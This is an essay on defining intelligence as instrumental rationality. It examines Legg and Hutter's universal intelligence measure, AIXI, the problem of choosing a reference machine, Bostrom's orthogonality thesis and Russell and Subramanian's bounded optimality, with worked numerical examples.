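# Is intelligence the ability to achieve goals? Definitions based on instrumental rationality and their counterexamples

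## What is instrumental rationality, and why equate it with intelligence?

Many definitions of intelligence in philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) describe it as skill at reaching goals, which philosophers call instrumental rationality. In *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Way writes that we show it when we take necessary and effective means to our ends. Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to intelligence. Some things reach goals without seeming intelligent, and some intelligent people do badly at reaching theirs. A rival account defines intelligence as the ability to adapt one's own motivations.

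Way's example is someone who decides to give up smoking. She acts rationally if she stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around other smokers, and irrationally if she takes no steps to quit. Giving up is her end, and not buying cigarettes is a means to it. Giving up may itself be a means to a further end. If she wants to give up only to stay healthy, and wants health for its own sake, then health is her final goal.

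The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also counts as means the steps that form part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and steps that prevent obstacles, as vaccination keeps illness from ruining a school year. A means may also have only some chance of working, and the definition starts to split into different versions for such cases.

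### Success, evidence and coherence

Suppose Ana wants more money, and her friend Ben offers her a bet on a fair coin. He pays her £3 if it lands heads, and she pays him £1 if it lands tails. Her average gain per toss is £1 (half of £3, less half of £1) and she can afford to lose, so she accepts. Ben offered these terms because he had dreamed of tails and felt sure of it, and the coin does land tails.

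If instrumental rationality means actual success, Ben showed it and Ana did not. If it means choosing what one's evidence gives one reason to expect will succeed, Ana showed it and Ben did not, because a dream is not evidence about a coin. If it means coherence between one's goals and the actions one chooses, both showed it, because each wanted money and did what seemed to them the way to get it.

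A person whose beliefs are all true can still be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window, and he intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Rage, grief or distraction can produce milder versions of the same failure. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip group such failures with other conflicts between a person's mental states, such as believing that great cooks never overcook eggs, that you are a great cook, and that you have just overcooked the eggs.

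Strictly, a person is incoherent in this way only if she intends an end, believes that she will reach it only by intending a certain means now, and still does not intend that means. Someone who has another route, or who can safely leave the step for later, is not incoherent. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of practical reason, noted that opportunities for incoherence may therefore be very rare. Coherence alone is a poor candidate for intelligence, since Ben was coherent too.

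AI researchers have mostly judged an agent's rationality by the evidence available to it. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that always selects the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its designer built in. The score, which they call the performance measure, reflects how well the agent's actions served the goal. In their example, a man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, finds no traffic, starts to cross, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet. He was rational but unlucky. Perfection would have required him to maximise actual performance, and nobody can build an agent that does this unless it can foresee the future.

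For Russell and Norvig, rationality includes gathering evidence. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking has no evidence of the approaching truck, but they still count him irrational, because looking first would have raised his expected performance.

### How a counterexample works

To equate intelligence with instrumental rationality is to say that a thing is intelligent if and only if it is instrumentally rational. A philosophy thesis by Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, puts the second half of that sentence into symbols. Let A be an agent, B(A) its actions and E its environment, meaning everything outside the agent that responds to what it does. The performance measure P then assigns a value to those actions in that environment, and A is instrumentally rational when the value is above some threshold D:

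P[B(A), E] > D

An "if and only if" can fail in two directions. If something scores above D but is not intelligent, then success is not sufficient for intelligence. Guan calls such cases shallow success, and one of the simplest is a student who solves a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure the teacher supplied. Many of these cases rely on the view, which Block defends in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation without being equally intelligent.

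If instead someone is intelligent but scores below D, then success is not necessary for intelligence. The philosopher Philipp Koralus gives a reason to expect many such people. He points out that almost any adult could do a little better, with no notable downside, by thinking certain things through slightly more. He calls this gap cognitive slack.

Moving the threshold to fix one kind of case can create the other. Lowering D admits the muddled but intelligent adult, but it may also admit the student with the memorised procedure. Guan makes this point with pairs of cases in which an unintelligent agent outscores an intelligent one. One such pair is enough to show that moving the threshold can't work, because any D low enough to admit the intelligent agent also admits the unintelligent one.

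Some definitions set no threshold for intelligence and equate better performance with more intelligence. An isolated counterexample is much less of a problem for these definitions, because a defender can accept that a thermostat, for example, has a very small amount of intelligence. The pairs of cases are still a problem, because the definitions rank the wrong agent higher. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, considers the view that nearly all living things, including bacteria and plants, are intelligent to some degree. He objects that this adds little to saying that they have cognition, and he prefers a threshold, even a vague one.

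Both forms of definition leave open whether the score belongs to an action or an agent. Ben's bet was a stupid action that paid off, and Ben may still be an intelligent man. Guan separates the two, judging an action by how well it did at the task in hand and an agent by how well it performs across many different environments, including some that suit it badly. A defender who applies the definition only to agents can deny that a lucky bet or an uncharacteristic blunder is a counterexample. Coelho Mollo's account is protected in the same way, because it requires appropriate behaviour "often enough" and excludes one-off successes that luck explains better. But someone then has to choose the environments, and the definition no longer explains what was stupid about Ben's bet, which most people could point out without knowing anything else about him.

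Guan and Coelho Mollo differ on how much odd cases should count. Guan relies heavily on intuitions about who is intelligent, while Coelho Mollo gives them very little weight. He wants a working description that biologists, psychologists and AI researchers can share, and he expects any such description to fail in contrived situations. That is a reasonable standard for a working description, but it is less useful to someone who holds that intelligence *is* instrumental rationality, because even one contrived exception would make that claim false.

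### The case for the equation

One advantage of equating intelligence with instrumental rationality is that the definition applies to almost anything that acts. Russell and Norvig count as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which includes a person with eyes and hands, a robot with cameras and motors, and a program that receives keystrokes and writes files. Coelho Mollo argues that a useful notion of intelligence must be neutral in this way. Researchers have historically favoured abilities that only humans seemed to have, such as understanding language or playing chess. A researcher who applies that standard to crows or octopuses measures them against needs and abilities they do not have. An animal's success at achieving its own goals is a fairer test, provided researchers can tell what those goals are.

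Equating intelligence with instrumental rationality also makes intelligence measurable. Behaviour is comparatively easy to observe, and an experimenter can score it without knowing how the mind behind it works. Russell and Norvig insist on scoring the state of the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own performance, because otherwise an agent could become perfectly rational by deluding itself. They give the example of people who fail to win a Nobel Prize and then decide they never wanted one.

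However, an observer directly sees only whether someone succeeded. Judging whether Ana bet well requires knowing what evidence she had, and judging whether the man on the windowsill was incoherent requires knowing what he intended. Actual success becomes a good guide to expected success when a choice is repeated enough times in the same conditions. If Ana took Ben's bet a hundred times, she would lose money overall only if fewer than 25 tosses came up heads, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. Actual success is a much worse guide for choices that come up once, such as whether to emigrate or whom to marry.

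A third attraction of equating intelligence with instrumental rationality is that we can call people intelligent whatever their goals are. We can call a burglar intelligent without approving of burglary. Writers usually cite David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, for this separation of reason from ends. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that we use reason to discover how causes and effects connect, but that these connections cannot move us unless we care about the things connected. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the arithmetic alone would not motivate him. Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions". He thinks a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that will not achieve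 our end because we have misjudged causes and effects. Otherwise, in his view, it is not unreasonable even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to scratching one's finger.

Hume's support for instrumental rationality is less clear than it looks. He adds that even in the two faulty cases it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable, not the passion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a number of scholars infer that he did not believe in instrumental rationality, or in any rational standard for action, only in standards for belief. Others contest that reading. On either reading, the man on the windowsill is a problem for the doctrine, because he is plainly irrational even though he has no false belief for reason to correct.

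Hume was writing about reason, so equating intelligence with instrumental rationality takes a further step. People who reject his psychology can still take it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality" and holds that almost any level of it could accompany almost any final goal. He says this claim does not presuppose Hume's theory of motivation.

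Finally, usage supports the equation. People readily call someone clever for finding a way to get what she wants, and researchers often define intelligence in similar terms. Coelho Mollo reviewed a century's worth of definitions, many from a collection by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose own measure of intelligence is also based on success. He found that a large number include the pursuit of goals. They also include behaving suitably across a wide range of tasks, adjusting when circumstances change, and learning from experience. Defenders of the equation can reply that an agent needs all of these to reach its goals in a varied and changing world.

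Coelho Mollo does not equate intelligence with instrumental rationality. He places rationality closer to optimal choice, so he thinks a creature can be intelligent while falling well short of it. He also thinks the chess computer Deep Blue could choose winning moves rationally without being intelligent. The first objection depends on how demanding the standard of rationality is, and a lower standard would answer it. The Deep Blue objection is harder to answer. The natural reply is that one game is too narrow a test, which again raises the question of which environments to include.

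### Identity and emergence

Guan uses the term "reduction thesis" for the claim that intelligence just is some form of instrumental rationality. People easily confuse this with a weaker claim, which Guan calls the "emergence thesis", that intelligence will arise as a by-product if engineers build machines solely to succeed.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described the field as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Anyone who accepts that description and also wants to define AI by its performance has to equate intelligence with instrumental rationality, because otherwise the machines may not be intelligent. Marvin Minsky, another founder, described AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, which leaves open whether the machines have any.

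If the identity holds, emergence follows trivially, since a sufficiently successful machine would already be intelligent. But emergence does not imply the identity. Training to run fast tends to strengthen the heart, even though speed and heart strength are different things. One runner with a weak heart would not show that the training fails in general. Similarly, the student with the memorised procedure is evidence against the identity but not against emergence. Emergence is a prediction about engineering, and testing it requires evidence about what happens when people build for performance alone.

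Anyone who predicts that intelligence will emerge from success needs a way to recognise intelligence other than by performance, because otherwise the prediction would mean only that success will emerge from success.

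## How is intelligence defined as success in reaching goals?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned success at reaching goals into a mathematical measure. They began with ten definitions of human intelligence from psychologists. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, included judgement and "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances" in his definition. Another definition is "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and Robert Sternberg's is "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain".

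Legg and Hutter found three recurring ideas in the list. First, intelligence belongs to an individual who is dealing with something outside herself. Second, talk of succeeding or profiting implies that she has a goal. Third, the emphasis on learning and adapting implies that she does not fully know her surroundings in advance, since otherwise she would have nothing to learn. They combined these ideas into a definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

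The list is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions for taking a similar view. Five refer to adapting or adjusting, and only Sternberg's is plainly about getting what one wants. Other definitions don't mention success. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities and leave open which ones produce it.

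### Agent, environment and reward

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history so far.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so she should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change her guess.

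The agent is given a reward because nobody can explain a task to a dog or to most machines. Trainers use treats instead. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what that takes, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle. The goal therefore comes from outside the agent, unlike the goal of someone who has decided to give up smoking. Legg and Hutter concede that in people the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But they cannot let the agent control its own reward, for much the same reason that Russell and Norvig do not let an agent judge its own performance. They allow that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence.

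An agent's success in an environment, V(π,μ), is the total reward it can expect there. Which of two agents earns more can depend on how long they are measured. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the explorer has 36 and the first agent about 90, but after 1,000 turns the explorer is ahead. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. How much early rewards count then depends on the environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1. Like Russell and Norvig's standard, V is an expected total, so bad luck on a single occasion does not lower it.

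### Weighting the environments

The measure combines an agent's results in infinitely many environments, so the total can't be finite if every environment has the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, an answer we would think perverse. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

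Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string can produce it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment that takes one bit to describe has a weight of 0.5, and one that takes ten bits has a weight of about 0.001.

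The weights depend only on an environment's complexity, and a complex environment is not always difficult. An elaborate world is easy if it gives the agent full reward whatever it does.

The length of a program also depends on the language. Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and whose code sets the length of each one. With that in place, the universal intelligence of an agent is

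Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

where Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. No computer can calculate K exactly, so nobody can work out Υ exactly either. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, and they expect any practical test to be an approximation.

Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Agent X scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 in them, and agent Y scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8.

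X: (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.125 × 0.2) = 0.525

Y: (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.125 × 0.8) = 0.45

Y does far better in two of the three environments, but X is rated more intelligent because its one good result is in the simplest environment.

### From random behaviour to AIXI

Legg and Hutter estimated how some agents would rank. An agent that acts at random comes last, at least among agents that are not trying to fail, because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue also scores very low because it excels only at chess, which has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe.

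A basic learner does better than either. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks at random. It cannot learn to alternate between two buttons because it ignores its own last move, so an agent that remembers its last two turns ranks higher. An agent that also plans two turns ahead ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a large one. Climbing and then sliding gives about five times as much reward as resting for two turns, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

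AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already designed, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, weights each one by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because it relies on K. The formula doesn't include how much computing an agent needs, but Stuart Russell's rival definition does.

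This order mostly agrees with common sense, which Legg and Hutter count in the measure's favour. AIXI's place at the top is not independent support, though, because they derived the measure from the equations for AIXI. They don't know where people would rank, but suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. An agent that does best on average can also do badly in the world we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says you would not want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of our environment do better here.

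### Changing the reference machine

A program that is short on one reference machine may be long on another, so a different machine could reverse the three weights in the example to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

X: (0.125 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2625

Y: (0.125 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6375

Now Y is far ahead, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Any reference machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. For many purposes this hardly matters, since a few extra bits make little difference to the measured complexity of a long string. But the weights in Υ depend exponentially on complexity, so a change of two bits multiplies or divides a weight by four, which is enough to turn 0.5 into 0.125.

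Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and they thought natural choices of machine would not much affect the order of their simple agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. Suppose AIXI is built on one machine and takes some first action. In one possible environment, that action leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell"), and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven"). A computer could simulate this environment, so the sum includes it, and on some reference machine it has 99.9% of the weight. Scored on that machine, this AIXI gets at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action gets at least 0.999.

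They also kept the scoring machine fixed and changed the machine on which AIXI bases its expectations. On some machines, AIXI starts out expecting that departing from a certain routine will probably lead to hell. It then follows the routine as long as doing so yields more than some tiny reward, and never discovers that it was wrong. Such an AIXI can score as close as you like to the lowest possible score. By similar reasoning, any behaviour that a computer could produce, including doing nothing, comes as close as you like to the highest possible score on some scoring machine.

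A bad starting assumption is much less dangerous for someone who is only predicting a sequence than for an agent that acts. The predictor sees each right answer whether or not she guessed it, so the assumption leads to a limited number of mistakes, whereas the agent sees only the results of what it did.

One agent would outrank another on every machine if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens, because for any agent, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. So if two agents' scores differ in any environment, either agent can come out ahead, depending on how the environments are weighted. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

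A defender can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. They describe how Markus Müller looked for a stable way to rate machines by how easily they imitate one another and found that none exists. Allowing only machines that need short translators to and from some ordinary machine might not exclude the contrived ones. A machine that makes AIXI fear hell may need only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the routine, but "do nothing" is a very short description. Someone would also have to choose which ordinary machine to use.

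### Attempts at repair

One way to narrow the choice is to require symmetry between reward and punishment. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) allow negative rewards and consider two conditions. The first is that an agent that would behave the same if rewards and punishments were swapped should score zero. The second is that if an agent is changed to seek punishment exactly as it used to seek reward, its score should change sign but keep the same size. They prove that any measure of this kind that meets one condition also meets the other. Symmetry prevents the most embarrassing result, a near-top score for an agent that does nothing, because such an agent ignores reward and so scores zero. It does not settle whether X or Y is more intelligent, since many symmetric weightings remain.

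Others propose building a machine or agreeing on one. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag and Hutter started from one machine and studied how to construct better ones, on which the more useful programs are short. Somebody still has to pick the starting machine and decide what is useful. For the related problem of learning from data, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone settle on a "Schelling point", an option that people can converge on because they expect others to. Agreement would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the Greenwich meridian did for longitudes, but it would not show that the agent with the higher score is more intelligent.

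*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses language models as reference machines. In its test, AI systems continue sequences that range from the weekdays backwards to combinations of several rules and facts. A sequence's difficulty is the lowest score of any hint found that gets a small language model to continue it correctly. The score is the number of bits needed to encode the hint, which is lower when the model assigns its words high probability, plus an allowance for how long the model takes to answer. Twelve systems attempted 51 sequences and solved the harder ones less often, with a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success.

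Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with three different reference models, and the results support the hope that natural machines give similar results. When the twelve systems are ranked by the highest difficulty at which they solve two thirds of the sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first on two of the reference models and Claude Fable 5.1 on the third. No system's rank differs by more than two places across the three.

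However, all three reference models learned from human writing, so we would expect similar things to count as simple under each. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture, and relying on human language makes the measure centred on people, which Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid. The test also covers only prediction, where the choice of machine causes the fewest problems. Legg and Hutter had criticised an earlier version for covering only prediction, since succeeding in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

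### A capacity instead of a result

Bostrom avoids the problem of weights by defining intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" rather than by a score. This skill is a capacity, whereas Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the result of having capacities.

The two definitions can give different results for the same agent. The AIXI described earlier, which expects hell if it leaves its routine, plans perfectly given its beliefs and in time learns to predict the results of its own actions. Its only failing is a false belief about actions it has never tried. Bostrom could credit it with considerable skill, but its universal intelligence may be close to the minimum. Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results, so they would accept even an enormous lookup table that scored well. Bostrom's definition at least gives us a reason to examine how the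 agent produces those results.

Its disadvantage is that it is much less exact. Bostrom does not say how to measure these skills, or how to weigh skill at prediction against skill at planning. In practice we would often judge the skills by how well someone does on tasks, so we would again have to decide which tasks to set. Bostrom also does not treat intelligence and instrumental rationality as identical, since he says an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

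Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, depends on this definition. He imagines a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. This is easy to accept if intelligence is skill at finding means, because that skill can serve any end, but much harder if intelligence includes good judgement about ends. Bostrom therefore states the thesis for intelligence and not for rationality, which some philosophers take to include more than this skill. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational, and Bostrom does not need to disagree, because the man may still predict and plan impeccably. Legg and Hutter's measure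 would not support the thesis so well, because a machine whose only goal was to count sand would score poorly, however cleverly it counted, unless it sought reward as a means to counting.

### Doubts about a single scale

Universal intelligence gives every agent one number, a weighted sum of its scores in different environments. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that this sum assumes success in one environment is comparable with success in another. Some researchers deny this, a view the paper calls pluralism. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distances and directions they have travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. For a pluralist, it makes no sense to ask whether the ant is a better navigator than an animal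 that uses landmarks. But Oldenburg and colleagues note that if we judge each species only in its own surroundings, every species that survives counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call an intelligence more general the wider the range of goals and environments it can handle. But they reject measuring intelligence on a single scale, because they think any way of listing all the possible goals and environments and deciding how much each should count would be arbitrary. If one weighting gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different number.

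This objection goes further than Leike and Hutter's. Even if we had a perfect way to choose the reference machine, and so knew which environments are simple, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would still ask why simplicity should decide how much each environment counts. The choice of weights matters a great deal, because Alexander and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any weighted measure of this kind ranks agents exactly as their performance in one particular environment would. That environment can be pictured as a test in which one of the original environments is drawn at random, with the weights as the odds, and the agent isn't told which. The agent's expected reward in that test equals its weighted average over all the environments, so choosing the weights is the same as choosing a single test.

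People usually choose intelligence tests that suit humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that humans would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and that we cannot talk to dolphins by echolocation. These failures would not make us unintelligent. They describe AI as "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, image classifiers can mislabel photographs that researchers have altered in ways people cannot see. On a single scale of intelligence, a system that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would rank far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to human optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, they don't think a high IQ score shows that an AI system has broad abilities.

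We can still make some comparisons without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric". Leike and Hutter's proof that any ranking can be reversed relies on environments built to punish one particular agent, and we might reasonably leave those out. The more closely abilities correlate, the more comparisons we can then settle. In people, scores on different mental tasks tend to correlate, which is the main evidence for a general factor of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this factor is a single real ability, and they point to animals that are excellent at a few things and poor at most others. Among current AI systems, the evidence so far favours a rough common scale. In Hernández-Orallo's study, ability at continuing sequences correlated at 0.76 with a broad index of AI capabilities. But that comparison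 covered only ten systems, all language models, so it gives us no reason to expect a common scale for language models and octopuses.

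## How well must an agent with limited computing power do to count as intelligent?

AIXI gets the highest possible universal intelligence partly because Legg and Hutter's formula ignores the time an agent would need to think, which real agents can't do. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, starts from a similar idea, that intelligence is the ability to act successfully, but he wanted a definition that some real machine was guaranteed to satisfy. He had worked one out with the computer scientist Devika Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They reach it through three other standards of rationality, each with a fault that leads to the next.

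### From perfect rationality to bounded optimality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected score, or utility, as Russell and Norvig's standard requires, and it has to choose instantly. Working out the best action takes time, and the world changes in the meantime, so no agent is perfectly rational except in the simplest environments. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of someone who correctly decides to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, but does so too late.

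We cannot thoroughly check our own beliefs for consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's point that 140 independent beliefs give about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which a very fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check. Perfect rationality also requires us to know everything that follows logically from what we already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that someone betting on a remote digit of π would therefore have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

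A calculatively rational agent eventually gives the answer that would have been best when it started thinking, however long that takes. Guan notes that this standard suits people who design algorithms, because they want a series of steps that leads to the right answer on any machine, fast or slow. But a chess program that meets the standard may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find its move, so it would lose on time in a tournament.

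Metalevel rationality therefore takes into account the time spent thinking. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of a course of thinking and the action it leads to. I. J. Good, another statistician, applied the idea to chess. With a time limit for each move, the ideal program examines the lines of play that lead it to the best move it could find within the limit. But working out which lines to examine also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move. Thinking about how to choose those lines would take still more time.

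Rough versions of metalevel rationality work well. For example, programmers limit how far ahead a chess program looks. Russell observes that human players seem to consider a few dozen lines at most and ignore replies that no sensible opponent would make. But the definition of metalevel rationality does not specify which of these shortcuts to use.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by applying to programs instead of to single decisions. A computer with a finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs. In Russell and Subramanian's example the memory is 8 megabytes, which allows 2^67,108,864 programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess. But under tournament conditions one of them, or several that tie, must get the best results on average, and that program is bounded-optimal. In symbols,

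l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M

M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, and V is the average utility that program l achieves in them when M runs it. "Argmax" means the program that makes V largest. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because a program that thinks for too long gets less utility.

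Someone still has to choose the environments and their probabilities, as with Legg and Hutter's weights. The choice matters less here, because an engineer can make it to suit the machine's job, and Russell and Subramanian do not try to rank all possible agents on one scale.

A best program always exists, but it can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their computer. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) cites AI researcher Shlomo Zilberstein, who agrees that bounded optimality is hard to achieve in practice.

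If we judge programs instead of actions, we also can't fault an agent for every bad action. A bounded-optimal chess player will sometimes make a bad move, because the program that plays best on average is not the best in every position. Russell concludes that there is no such thing as the rational action for an agent with limited computing power, so we can only ask which program would do best on average.

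### A worked example

Suppose a machine can run three programs, which take 1, 4 and 10 seconds and give answers of quality 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Each second of running time reduces the value of the answer by 0.05. Russell and Subramanian prove that when every second reduces the value by the same amount, the best choice is the single program with the highest quality after subtracting the reduction for its running time.

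| Program | Quality | Score on the original machine | Score on a machine ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.6 − 0.005 = 0.595 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88 |
| Slow | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95 |

The middle program is bounded-optimal on the original machine, and the slow one is bounded-optimal on the faster machine. The slow program would be best on both machines by the standard of calculative rationality, because its answer is the best. Perfect rationality would require an answer of quality 1.0 immediately, which none of the programs can give on either machine.

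The best program also depends on the kind of time pressure. Suppose taking longer carries no penalty in itself, but someone will demand an answer at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and an agent with no answer ready scores nothing. On the original machine, the quick program finishes in time nine times in ten, so it averages 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The middle program finishes in time six times in ten and also averages 0.54. Running the quick program and then the middle one averages 0.69, because the agent can give a rough answer if asked while it is still working on a better one.

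Russell and Subramanian found a similar advantage in a model of a mail sorter. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the sorter has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. When letters arrived at about six a minute, the rate at which the sorter did best, a well-chosen sequence of reading programs scored about 7% higher than the best single program, without any extra computing power.

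Because the very best program is so hard to identify, Russell and Subramanian also propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. They borrow the idea from the study of algorithms, where researchers care about how running time grows as problems get larger and ignore constant factors. In the simpler of two versions, a program l meets the standard if there is some number k such that, for every program l′,

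V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**)

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. So the program may need better hardware, but with it the program must do at least as well as any program does on the original machine. The slow program in the example qualifies. On a machine twice as fast it would take 5 seconds and score 0.75, which beats the 0.70 that was the best score before. The quick program does not qualify, because its score can never rise above 0.6, however fast the machine.

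If k can be any size, even the chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long might qualify. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that met the standard unless k were enormous. The version they mostly use is also harder to satisfy through speed alone. It compares programs' worst results at each level of environment complexity, and the same k has to work at every level above some starting point. A program therefore fails if it falls further and further behind its rivals as problems get harder.

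The looser standard makes it possible to build one program that works under any kind of time pressure. It runs other programs in sequence, the first designed for a deadline of one second, the next for two seconds, then four, and so on. If each is the best for its deadline, a machine four times as fast makes up for the time spent on the earlier attempts.

### Cognitive slack

A machine can always run some bounded-optimal program, but people almost never do if Koralus is right about cognitive slack, the small improvement that almost any adult could make without giving up anything notable. In the passage that Guan quotes from *Reason and Inquiry* (2022), Koralus says that people could follow "a slightly better feasible procedure", which would be an improvement by their own standards.

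Those last words make the objection apply to bounded optimality. A person who falls short of perfect rationality can reply that better thinking would have taken too long, or that a human brain couldn't have done it. Neither reply works if the better procedure is feasible and takes almost no time or effort. So if intelligence requires bounded optimality, hardly any adult is intelligent.

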